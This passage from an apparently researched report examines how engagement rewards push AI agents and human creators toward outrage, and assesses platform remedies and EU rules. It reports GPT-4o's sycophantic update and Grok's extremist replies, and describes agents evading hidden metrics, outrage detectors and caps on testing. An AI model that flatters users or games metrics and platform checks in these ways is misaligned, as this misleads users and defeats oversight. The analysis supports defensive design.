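Hashemi and Macy also tested a simple way to restrain the agents. They asked 500 agents that had posted toxic content whether they would share one of those posts again. Agents prompted to consider the harm first were 43% less willing. The test measured only what agents said they would do, which might differ from what they would actually post.

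### Two systems trained on people's reactions

AI systems have learned from live human feedback, usually after a company collected the reactions and trained a model on them. Meta's click-trained advertising model, described earlier, is an example. Advertisers with the new model got more clicks and also created more versions of their ads.

Meta built in corrections from the start by applying penalties during training and giving advertisers the final say over each text. These limits may have prevented some exaggeration, but the trial's main result is about clicks, so it doesn't show whether the ads became more sensational or less accurate. Meta also trained the model before the trial began, so the ten weeks tested one round of learning, not a continuing loop.

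On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI had to correct it. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

Part of the reward for this update came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the new rewards had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also concluded that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

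OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had done well in standard tests before release, and users in a small trial had liked the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. Asking users whether they liked the model was a poor way to catch the fault, since user approval had helped to cause it.

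The episode shows that, outside a laboratory, a reward from real users can weaken restraint that a developer deliberately trained into a model, as simulated users did in Williams and colleagues' experiments. It doesn't show that a model rewarded with likes would post outrage, because the conversations were private. The update reached a vast number of people within days. OpenAI could also remove it for all of them at once, which no platform could do with a million creators who had each learned the same bad habit.

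### AI-made content with people in charge

Much of the AI-made content on human platforms comes from people who use AI to earn views or money. Estimates of the amount depend on what researchers count. The marketing firm Graphite, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), ran a detector over 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated that AI had written about half of the new ones since late 2024. But it also found that people had written most of the articles that appeared in Google's search results, so AI's share of what people read may be much smaller than its share of what is published.

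AI-made videos have found large audiences. The *AI Slop Report* (2025), by the video-editing company Kapwing, examined 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels and found 278 that consisted entirely of low-quality AI videos, with 63 billion views in total. Kapwing also opened a new account, and 104 of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it were AI-made. "Low quality" is a judgement, and one new account may not be typical.

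In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), DiResta and Goldstein studied more than 100 Facebook pages that posted AI-generated images. One image got 40 million views. The pages' owners seemed to want money or attention rather than political influence. Many commenters didn't seem to realise the images were artificial.

People may react differently to content when they know AI wrote it. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain rated news headlines. An "AI-generated" label made them less willing to share a headline and less likely to believe it, even if it was true or a person had written it. Labeling a headline "false" had about three times the effect.

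But a label doesn't necessarily make a message less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments changed people's views about equally whether or not a label named AI as the author. A labelled agent might therefore get fewer shares per post but still influence the people who read it. Neither experiment tested whether a label changes the relative reward for angry and calm posts, a change that would alter the direction of an agent's learning.

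AI-made content is also getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents.

If the cost of drafting a post falls as quickly, an operator who could afford 10 drafts one year could afford 130 the next. In the earlier best-of-n example, with $r = 0.2$, outrage would then rise by about 0.52 standard deviations instead of 0.31, and only if a model scores the drafts instead of a test audience. Cheap AI makes more difference if the operator spends the savings on 13 times as many accounts or on more rounds of learning.

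### Do the outputs grow alike?

If agents chase the same metrics, their posts might converge. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, examined nearly five months of data on 30,076 Moltbook agents that posted regularly. Over time, each agent's posts became less varied, and the agents became slightly more alike.

Other studies of the site seem to disagree. Li, Li and Zhou saw no narrowing in the early weeks, and *Attraction, Not Adaptation* reports that posts across the site became more diverse. Part of the difference may come from how the studies measured similarity. Lai and colleagues compared each post with the five most similar posts by other agents, while *Attraction, Not Adaptation* compared random pairs. Posts can spread over more subjects, which makes random pairs less alike, while each post also gains more near-copies.

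Researchers disagree about Moltbook's communities too. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* found that the communities' vocabularies grew further apart. But *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) reports that the communities were less distinct from one another than Reddit's, and that the link between a community's identity and its content weakened over time.

Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 to find out why some agents stayed original. The owners of the more varied agents gave them a wide range of unusual material and changed it when the posts became repetitive. Other owners also noticed repetition but minded it less. The two groups of owners may differ in other ways, so we can't conclude from the interviews that new material kept the agents varied.

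Posts on Moltbook grew more alike even though votes had little measurable effect on them. AI-assisted creative work shows the same tendency without an audience. Lai and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of toy ideas developed with AI overlapped, compared with none of those from people working alone. So if AI-run accounts on a human platform start to sound the same, that alone wouldn't show that they are chasing engagement.

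### Agents that run their own public accounts

Public research has no good record of the case that matters most here, an AI agent that ran an account for a human audience, read its own metrics and changed its posts in response. Companies and marketers may well have such agents, but published figures about AI-made content rarely separate an agent's choices from its operator's. To separate them, researchers would need to see the metrics the agent read, the drafts it rejected and every change its operator made to the prompt.

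Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, resembles an agent that learns from a live audience in some ways. It replies publicly to users from its own account on X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In a public apology, xAI blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and had reinstated old instructions, including ones telling Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. xAI removed the instructions, which it said had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

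Grok was copying the people it was talking to, which is closer to norm learning than to adaptation. It had not learned this behavior from likes, and xAI did not attribute it to a change in the underlying model.

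## Experiments that changed feed ranking or visible metrics

xAI could change Grok's instructions because it runs Grok. A platform can't rewrite the instructions of every person and agent that posts there, but it can change which posts readers see and which reactions authors see. Whether such a remedy would change what people post depends on whether it changes the reward they learn from. For likes, that reward is

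$$\text{likes} = \text{views} \times \text{likes per view}.$$

Ranking mainly affects the number of views. Suppose 3% of readers like an author's calm post and 3% like an angry one, but the feed shows the calm post to 1,000 people and the angry one to 2,000. The author gets 30 likes for the first and 60 for the second, and may conclude that readers prefer anger. If the platform showed both posts equally often, the author would no longer reach that conclusion.

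Most ranking experiments have the same limitation as Facebook's holdout. They change what a few hundred or a thousand readers see, which hardly affects any author's like count.

### What engagement-based ranking adds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One feed contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated all the tweets in random order.

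Users judged tweet authors in the engagement-based feed to be angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political tweets. The engagement-based feed also contained more hostility toward political opponents (0.24 standard deviations), and its political tweets made users feel worse about their political opponents. Users were less keen to see these political tweets than those in the chronological feed. GPT-4's ratings of the tweets gave similar results.

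If Twitter chose each user's ten tweets from 1,000 candidates, which is a guess, a correlation of about 0.18 between anger and ranking score would produce the 0.47 difference. That is close to the illustrative value of 0.2 for $r$, but it comes from comparing tweets by different authors, and the ranked feed could include accounts the user didn't follow.

The study covered a single point in time and didn't measure what anyone posted afterwards. Milli and colleagues point out that if users had already learned to write what the ranking promoted, the chronological feed would contain some of those posts too. The comparison would then understate the ranking's long-term effect.

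A chronological feed removes the advantage that ranking gives to anger, but it rewards frequent posting. If someone follows 100 people who each post once a day and an AI agent that posts 100 times a day, the agent's posts will fill half the feed. Retweets can still spread angry posts. So the equilibrium argument that readers may be better off with random selection doesn't directly apply to a chronological feed.

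### X and the people who reply

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X users' feeds with their values. The researchers recruited 715 Americans in September and October 2024 and collected their feeds with a browser extension. A language model identified which of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring or personal security, each post expressed.

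People tended to follow accounts whose posts expressed their own values (average correlation 0.30). But the values X's ranking boosted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies could explain this. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched less well, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that went against their values. X's ranking code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, the quarrelsome post in the earlier example would score 0.59 and the pleasant one about 0.24. A user who argues with a post could therefore be shown more posts like it, argue with those too, and unintentionally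 reward the people who wrote them.

The researchers didn't test this loop, and they say that future work must. They recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement overall, and at that rate only about 65 of the 961 would be replies.

The paper measured values, and a post can conflict with someone's values without expressing outrage. It also didn't track whether the people who wrote the posts changed. News coverage still described the findings as evidence about ragebait, and Epstein spoke of a feedback loop of outrage in an interview for Gault's (2026) *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

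X may have changed the reward since then. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *斯坦福大学研究*, said the platform had cut recommendations of ragebait by a factor of ten after the results came out. If so, users who post ragebait should have lost many of their views, and researchers could check whether those users changed their tone more than others did.

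### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used their data to test an alternative feed, sorting each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them and keeping the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

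If a platform adopted this ranking, a politician whose followers are mostly from their own party could still gain views by attacking the other party. An AI agent with a similar audience would learn that such attacks gain views.

Users could only answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility toward opponents, hostile content fell sharply without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. But they had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them from the engagement-based feed. A platform could find many more civil tweets from the other side.

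*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, that let people choose more directly by setting weights on the values they wanted to see in their feeds. The resulting feeds reflected those values. Neither this work nor Milli and colleagues' showed what would happen to creators once such feeds became common.

Platforms might refuse to adopt this kind of ranking because they earn money from the time people spend on them. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* partly answers this concern. People were more likely to accept recommendations based on what they chose, and enjoyed them more. But they felt better off with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted, and were more willing to pay for that service and use it again. A platform could therefore lose clicks in the short term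 but keep more of its users.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a different feed ranking on people as they used X. A version of the study appeared in *Science* in 2025. In summer 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts that had at least four.

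After leaving the feeds unchanged for three days, the extension altered them for a week. One group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more. On a 0-to-100 scale of warmth toward the other party, the first group ended up 2.1 degrees higher than its control group, and the second 2.5 degrees lower. The researchers compare these shifts to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The first group also reported less anger while reading its feed, but this effect had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

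Piccardi and colleagues measured how often participants posted and replied, and found no significant difference. They didn't report whether the posts became calmer. A reader who sees less hostility might learn that norm and write less of it, but a week may be too short for this, and the experiment barely changed the reactions participants received.

Before the study changed the feeds, participants liked 4.6% of the flagged posts they viewed and 5.2% of other political posts, and reposted both at nearly the same rate. A flagged post would therefore need about 14% more views to get as many likes as another political post. If this holds more widely, hostile political posts get more likes mainly because more people see them, and a platform could remove much of the reward for posting them by changing the ranking.

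That conclusion is uncertain because X had already chosen the posts in these feeds. If X left out hostile posts that were unlikely to attract attention, the average reaction to the remaining ones would overstate how much readers like hostility. The average would understate it if X showed hostile posts to people who only wanted to argue with them.

If Piccardi and colleagues' reordering were applied to everyone, a flagged post could lose about nine-tenths of its views. Only an experiment that applied the reordering to some authors' posts and not others' could show how authors would respond.

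*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* describes a Twitter field experiment that assigned views by author. The researchers had some users' posts shown more often, and those users received more engagement on average. Most didn't significantly change their behaviour, but some posted much more and spent more time on the platform. The finding concerns how much people posted, not the tone of their posts. It still suggests that a change in ranking might have little effect on most people and a large effect on a few. An agent instructed to maximise engagement would probably respond like those few.

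### Hiding the count

A platform can hide how many people liked a post rather than change how many see it. Instagram began testing this in 2019 to try to make the site less competitive, according to *Instagram Test Hides the Number of Likes From News Feeds* (Leung, 2019). Instagram wanted people to post more authentic content and worry less about getting the most likes, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Instagram likes disappearing*.

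But the test hid the totals from readers more than from authors, who could still open a list of everyone who had liked a post. Bird & Bird's *What a future without social media likes could mean for industry* notes that Instagram also said measurement tools for businesses and creators would keep working. Most of the reward therefore remained, and authors who checked the statistics could learn from them as before, though hiding totals might reduce imitation among readers.

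The published result of Instagram's test of hiding likes was about well-being. Grosser says in *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt* that Instagram found no particular effect, and objects that the test left all the other metrics in place. The published result didn't establish whether anyone posted differently. Instagram later made hiding likes optional, and fewer than 3% of its creators had chosen to do so by August 2021, according to CreatorIQ's *Less than 3% of Instagram Creators Are Hiding Public Like Counts* (2021).

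In June 2024, X hid who had liked a post but continued to show the total number of likes. If people had been too embarrassed to like controversial posts publicly, likes for such posts should have risen. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) compared accounts whose posts were riskier to like publicly with accounts whose posts were less risky, and detected no difference in how likes changed. Privacy apparently didn't make controversial posts more rewarding to post, but the study measured readers' likes, not what authors posted next.

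An AI agent could get around a hidden like count more easily than a person could. If the list of likers is available, the agent can count the names. Otherwise, it can use comments, new followers or visits to a website it links to. Software can do this automatically for every post, which a person might not bother to do.

The platform could respond by hiding the statistics from the author too, or by adding random noise to them. Suppose the noise has the same variance as true engagement across an agent's drafts. The correlation between the displayed and true figures then falls to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, and best-of-n selection produces 29% less outrage. But if an operator tests the same drafts on 100 similar accounts and averages the results, the correlation rises to 0.995, and the noise offers almost no protection.

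Hiding every signal on the platform would work better, though an agent selling something could still learn from its sales. Hiding only some signals could make the agent drift in a different direction, since provocative posts may get more comments while polite ones get more new followers.

### Asking readers whether they trust a post

Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, changed the reward and then measured what people shared. They first asked 106 Americans to react to 100 news posts, half true and half false, with any combination of "like", "dislike", "trust" and "distrust" buttons. The percentages below come from the paper's averages and its differences between true and false posts.

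| Button | Used on true posts | Used on false posts |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 22% | 16% |
| Trust | 33% | 23% |
| Dislike | 22% | 25% |
| Distrust | 26% | 42% |

Another 288 people then chose whether to share each post. Depending on their group, they saw how many likes, dislikes, trusts or distrusts the post had received, or saw no feedback. They believed the reactions were live, but the numbers came from the first experiment.

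People given trust or distrust feedback shared true posts more often than false ones, by 18 percentage points. The difference was about 8.5 points for people given likes or dislikes, and about the same for those given no feedback. The total number of posts shared didn't differ significantly between the groups. A further experiment with 391 people, some of whom saw trusts and distrusts together, gave similar results.

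People therefore changed what they shared when the reward changed, which none of the ranking experiments on readers could show. However, they chose from existing posts rather than writing their own. The effect was also on the accuracy of what they shared, so it doesn't tell us whether people would become less angry, since an outraged post about a real scandal could win many trusts.

The table suggests that part of the effect may have come from the word "trust" itself. True posts got about 1.4 times as many trusts as false posts, but also about 1.4 times as many likes. Distrusts separated true from false much more clearly, yet the groups that saw only trusts and only distrusts shared with almost equal accuracy. The word may have reminded people to think about accuracy. An AI agent that reads only the numbers might not be prompted in the same way.

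The platform's formula for combining the buttons would matter to such an agent. If the platform counted only trusts, a false post could make up for its lower trust rate by reaching 43% more people. If it subtracted distrusts from trusts, a true post would gain about 7 points per 100 readers and a false one would lose about 19, so spreading the false post more widely would lower its score.

On a real platform, people might click "distrust" on anything from the other party. Globig and colleagues addressed a related problem in the further experiment by using 40 posts that Democrats and Republicans had trusted to a similar degree. In the first experiment, both Democrats and Republicans used the trust buttons more accurately than the like buttons, which is some reason for optimism. However, those participants had nothing to gain by lying, whereas an organised group trying to bury a true story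 would.

Wu and Zhao tried adding a score that doesn't depend on other readers. An AI model rated comments from 0 to 10 on criteria from positive psychology, such as whether they supported well-being and constructive conversation. Participants chose between comments shown with no scores, a popularity score, the AI's score or both.

When participants saw only popularity scores, they chose the comment that the AI rated higher 50.9% of the time, almost exactly what chance would produce. When they saw both scores, they chose it 68.5% of the time. Adding the AI score therefore changed which comment people selected in the experiment, even with popularity visible, but the researchers didn't test whether commenters who received low scores wrote kinder comments later.

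### Approval from both sides

A platform could also favour posts that people on opposite political sides approve of, which is known as bridging-based ranking. Suppose an attack on the other party gets likes from 12% of readers on the author's side and 0.5% on the other side, while a post about repairing a bridge gets likes from 4% of each. If both groups are the same size, the attack gets more likes in total. But if the platform ranks posts by the lower of the two percentages, the post about the bridge ranks higher, with 4% against 0.5%.

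If enough of the author's readers got this feed, the attack would lose views and then likes, so the reward would change even if the author never saw the new score. The feed wouldn't remove every kind of outrage, however. Posts about United Airlines dragging a passenger off a plane might have done well, because people of any political party could have been furious about it.

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested a related remedy and five others on a platform of 500 simulated users. GPT-4o mini played each user, following a biography based on American survey data. The users wrote posts about news stories, reposted others and chose whom to follow. The researchers ran each version five times, for 10,000 steps each time.

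For bridging, the researchers used a tool that scores a post's empathy and reasoning, and didn't measure whether both sides approved of the post. The second column below gives the average follower count of the most-followed user.

| Change to the feed or profiles | Most followers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | Users mostly followed their own party |
| Newest posts first | 56 | More equal attention, but a larger advantage for strong partisans |
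| Less-reposted posts first | 132 | Somewhat more equal attention |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Empathetic and reasoned posts first | 168 | Smaller advantage for partisans, but slightly less equal attention overall |
| Repost and follower counts hidden | 190 | More reposting and following |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | Little change |

None of the changes fixed all the problems, and some improved one problem but made another worse. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come more from how people repost and follow others than from ranking algorithms. They call their results upper bounds because they applied each ranking change more strongly than a real company would.

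But the ranking changes affected only half of each feed. The other half still came from accounts the user followed, and a real platform could change that too. The original version filled half of each feed with popular posts from strangers, so it already ranked partly by engagement. The chronological version is better evidence that the problems can arise without engagement-based ranking.

Partisans had a small advantage to begin with. The average correlation between a user's partisanship and number of followers was 0.11, and in one of the five original runs it was 0.01. Five runs leave considerable uncertainty about small differences between the remedies.

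### What AI-played users can establish

A simulation like this can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a pattern, and it can reveal side effects worth checking, such as the larger advantage for partisans in a chronological feed. It can't show how large an effect would be among people, because AI models may select different posts than people would. Larooij and Törnberg describe their findings as a starting point and not definitive.

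*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) showed 13,835 AI-simulated users real posts from X over 20 steps. Adding verified news to feeds, moving it higher and attaching celebrity endorsements all increased engagement with it, and moving it higher had the largest effect. The researchers compared the effect of adding news with results from a similar experiment on people, and found it was in the same direction and of similar size for a given dose. This supports the simulation's results for adding news, but its results for the other two changes could still be wrong.

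These simulations may be better evidence about AI agents than about people, since AI models made the choices. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, the models' explanations often cited follower counts as a sign of a user's influence, and the models followed more users when the counts were hidden. Visible metrics can therefore affect an AI model even if nobody trains it to pursue them. But the researchers measured the network the users formed, and didn't test whether an agent's posts became angrier after its angry posts succeeded.

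### Creators can learn the new score

Any replacement metric that brings views or money gives creators a reason to pursue it. A user of Piccardi and colleagues' system could learn to write hostile posts with only three of the eight features, since the system flags posts with four. An agent with access to Wu and Zhao's scoring model could test a thousand drafts before publishing one, and so learn which kinds score well without a live audience.

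Imperfect measurement limits how much a penalty on outrage can do, even before anyone tries to evade it. Suppose a platform ranks posts by engagement minus $\lambda$ times a detector's outrage score, measured in standard deviations. If the detector's score has correlation $q$ with actual outrage, and its errors have nothing to do with engagement, the best of $n$ drafts will be angrier than average by

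$$\frac{r-\lambda q}{\sqrt{1-2\lambda qr+\lambda^2}}\;m_n.$$

With a perfect detector ($q=1$) and $r=0.2$, a penalty of 0.2 removes the rise, as in the earlier calculation. If $q$ is 0.5, the same penalty removes only half of the rise, and the platform must double it to remove the rest. If $q$ then falls to 0.25 because creators learn to express outrage in ways the detector misses, almost half of the original rise returns. In the *CHASE* simulation, a similar correlation halved within 20 rounds of rewriting for one group of documents.

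But the platform can retrain its detector on new posts, keep the details secret and use several measures that are hard to satisfy at once. Even a simple correction can reduce the reach of some harmful posts, as it did when Facebook stopped counting angry reactions. Gaming the new score may also do less harm than gaming the old one. If an agent has to write a civil post to score well, readers get a civil post whether or not the agent values civility.

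Surveys are harder to game than a published formula because an agent can't easily know how readers will answer. But few people answer them, so the platform has to train a model to predict everyone else's answers. Milli and colleagues note that this is harder than predicting clicks because there is much less data. An agent could still learn to exploit the model's mistakes, and the platform would need new survey answers to find and correct them.

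## Rules on pay, posting volume and automated accounts

A platform can set rules on which accounts it pays, how many drafts they may test and whether they must disclose that they are automated, even if it can't measure outrage reliably. Almost none of these rules has had a proper trial, so any estimate of their effect on drift depends mostly on the best-of-n model.

### Who gets paid

X began moving creators to a new payment scheme on 8 September 2026. Under X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, a view counts towards payment only if it comes from a paying subscriber in the main feed. To apply, an account needs at least 500 verified followers and 500,000 main-feed views from verified users over 90 days. Copied posts, misleading posts and posts "created or posted using automated means" earn nothing.

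An AI agent that followed these rules would earn nothing from X, whatever it wrote. For everyone else, the scheme still rewards attention. The old scheme paid people even if they deliberately provoked readers, according to Digiday's *X creates a new revenue model for creators*. Under the new scheme, a rant in its author's own words counts as original, and although X refuses to pay for abusive content, a rant can be furious without being abusive. TechRepublic criticised the old scheme's entry thresholds for favouring accounts that could attract broad attention quickly, and the new scheme has thresholds too.

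The rules reduce the reward for inaccuracy by paying nothing for a post that has a helpful Community Note, a correction written and rated by other users. If a false claim brings a post 20% more paid views, the false version still earns more on average than an accurate one as long as its chance of getting a note is below one in six.

X also withholds pay from people who beg for reactions. In July 2026, Nikita Bier, then its head of product, announced that anyone who solicited engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replied, would lose their place in the revenue scheme and could be suspended. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X uses Grok to find the offenders. Bier added that X had detected 1.5 million copied posts in a single cycle, though that figure doesn't measure whether anyone started to write better posts.

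The ban removes the reward for asking for replies. An agent could still get them by insulting someone, so the ban might make outrage relatively more attractive.

YouTube's rules come closer to penalising sensationalism. YouTube refuses to let channels earn money from three kinds of content:

- generic or repetitive videos, such as those that put the same characters in the same situation over and over again
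- videos that rely on emotionally manipulative formulas or exist only to shock, such as a series about animals in exaggerated distress
- AI personas that pose as human experts on health, law, money or politics.

YouTube introduced these categories in July 2026 to replace a rule against "inauthentic content". Its head of trust and safety said the underlying policy hadn't changed, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*. Creators may still use AI, but each video must differ in substance from the last, so an operator who fills a channel from one template has to put more work into each post. The rule against shock videos lowers the reward for one kind of sensationalism, but an angry political commentator with something new to say each day would break neither rule.

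Videos that break these rules can stay online if they follow YouTube's general guidelines. In March 2026, X likewise stopped paying people who posted AI-generated war footage without a label but let them keep posting (404 Media, *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage*, 2026). Losing pay matters little to an operator who sells merchandise or wants votes. X doesn't pay political organisations at all, so it can't use pay to restrain parties like those whose posts turned negative on Facebook.

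### What detection errors cost honest creators

People upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). YouTube's reviewers can't check them all, so they may focus on a channel's main theme, newest videos and most-viewed videos. They could get a poor first impression of a careful teacher's channel if its one silly video went viral.

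Even an accurate detector can flag more honest creators than rule-breakers if rule-breakers are rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 paid accounts break a rule, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 rule-breakers and 990 honest creators. Neither X nor YouTube gives an error rate in its rules.

X allows two offences, which protects people who post rarely from Grok's mistakes. If Grok wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, someone with 200 harmless posts has about a 0.1% chance of being flagged three times. For someone with 1,000, the chance is 8%, unless old offences expire. But the mistakes probably aren't independent, because Grok may misread similar posts in the same way. A gardener who ends every post by asking readers to reply with a photo of their roses might be wrongly flagged three times in a week.

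A wrongly flagged creator can appeal on both YouTube and X, but may have to wait for the money. YouTube can delay payments for up to 90 days while it investigates a violation. X allows one appeal against a rejected application, after which the creator must wait 90 days to apply again. A wrong flag does more harm to a person with a single channel, who may lose their whole income, than to an operator who can absorb the loss of one account out of 100.

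### Limits on testing

Platforms can also limit how active an account can be. Moltbook's cap on new agents shows that such limits can reduce volume, but not whether they slow drift. No published trial seems to have tested that, so the figures here are inferred from the best-of-n model.

Suppose an agent works in rounds of ten drafts, with the earlier values of $r = 0.2$ for the link between outrage and engagement and $h = 0.5$ for the share of a success that carries over. Each round moves its average draft by

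$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 1.54 = 0.15$$

standard deviations.

| Daily limit | Drafts tested | Posts published | Daily rise in outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 1.5 |
| One published post | 100 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ten tested drafts | 10 | 1 | 0.15 |

If an agent learns from every draft it tests and can test drafts without publishing them, for example by showing them to small groups of readers as advertisements, capping its published posts doesn't slow its learning. The cap does reduce how many of its posts people see. If the agent can test a draft only by publishing it, a cap on posts also caps the number of drafts it can test.

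YouTube's tool for testing titles and thumbnails accepts at most three per video, which limits the number of versions tried, even if that wasn't its purpose. A more general cap would be easier to evade, because an agent with ten accounts could run ten tests on each and still reach 100. An agent can also score drafts with a predictive model without the platform seeing, though it would still need fresh reactions to keep the model up to date.

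A fee on each tested draft would discourage testing without forbidding it. Suppose one standard deviation of extra engagement is worth $1 to an operator, and each draft costs 0.04 cents to write. If tests are free and perfectly accurate, the operator profits most by trying about 700 drafts for each post, and outrage rises by 0.63 standard deviations. With a 5-cent fee, the eleventh draft adds engagement worth less than the draft costs, so the operator stops at ten and outrage rises by 0.31. With a 20-cent fee, the operator stops at three and outrage rises by 0.17.

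A fee of 5 cents per draft would cost someone who publishes a single untested draft little or nothing. But an operator who expected to earn $100 from the same extra engagement would still test hundreds of drafts, so fees are least effective against the operators with the most to gain.

### Slower and coarser metrics

Platforms could also delay the counts, which acts on the speed of learning. YouTube lets creators compare videos after 60 minutes, so an agent could finish ten rounds of ten drafts in a day, each building on the last. If the platform withheld all counts until the next day, the agent would have to test its 100 drafts in one batch. Its average draft would then move by

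$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 2.51 = 0.25$$

standard deviations instead of 1.5. The delay cuts the drift by about five-sixths without reducing the number of tests.

The delay would work only if it also covered the counts that readers see, because otherwise the agent could read them from the page. Editors would lose the chance to replace a confusing headline while a story is still news.

Less precise counts would make extra drafts less useful. If authors learned only whether a post had done better or worse than average, an agent would have to pick at random among the better drafts. Engagement with those drafts averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, so outrage would rise by 0.16 whether the agent tested 10 drafts or 100. With exact counts, it would rise by 0.31 with 10 drafts and 0.50 with 100. The agent could recover some precision by testing the same draft many times on different readers,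 but a cap or a fee would make that harder.

### Proving who is behind an account

A limit on tests works only if the platform can tell which accounts share an operator. X's blue check doesn't show this, since anyone with a Premium subscription can have one. X requires an identity check, run by the payment company Stripe, before it pays a creator. But an operator could still test drafts on accounts that X doesn't pay, then publish the most successful ones from an account that it does.

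A stricter platform could ask every operator for proof of personhood, a credential showing that a real person stands behind an account and that the same person hasn't already used up their allowance. This would cap the number of versions each person could try, however many accounts they ran. It would also make it harder for operators to escape a bad reputation by opening another account. Some operators would pay strangers for their credentials, but that would make each extra account more expensive.

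The technology for verifying an AI agent's identity and permissions partly exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold verifiable records of both.

### Disclosure under the EU's AI Act

The same guidelines explain Article 50 of the AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required certain AI systems to disclose that they are AI. The guidelines list AI bots on social networks among the systems covered. An agent must also disclose who it is acting for. This duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

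The duty applies to systems that can have a two-way exchange with people. It clearly covers an agent that answers comments, but it's harder to say whether it covers one that only publishes posts and reads its like counts. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

Such an agent may still need labels on its posts. Anyone who uses AI professionally must label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as politics or public health. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that an activity is professional if it regularly earns money. The text needs no label if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just correct the spelling. Review by another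 AI system doesn't count, and the exemption no longer applies if AI makes substantive edits after the review.

An operator can therefore choose between a label that costs almost nothing and a review that takes somebody's time. A five-minute check by a person paid $24 an hour costs $2. If the operator had to review every draft shown to readers, testing each draft would cost an extra $2. In the earlier example, where a standard deviation of engagement was worth $1, testing even a second draft would cost more than it was expected to gain.

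Most operators would presumably choose the label, even if it meant their posts were shared somewhat less. If the label reduced shares of calm and angry posts by the same proportion, the agent would still learn that angry posts are shared more. Labels therefore give readers useful information but may not slow the agent's drift toward anger.

AI companies must also put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. From 2 February 2027, companies must also make watermark detection tools work together, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. Platforms able to read the marks could find automated posts without relying on operators to disclose them.

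### Platform duties and American state laws

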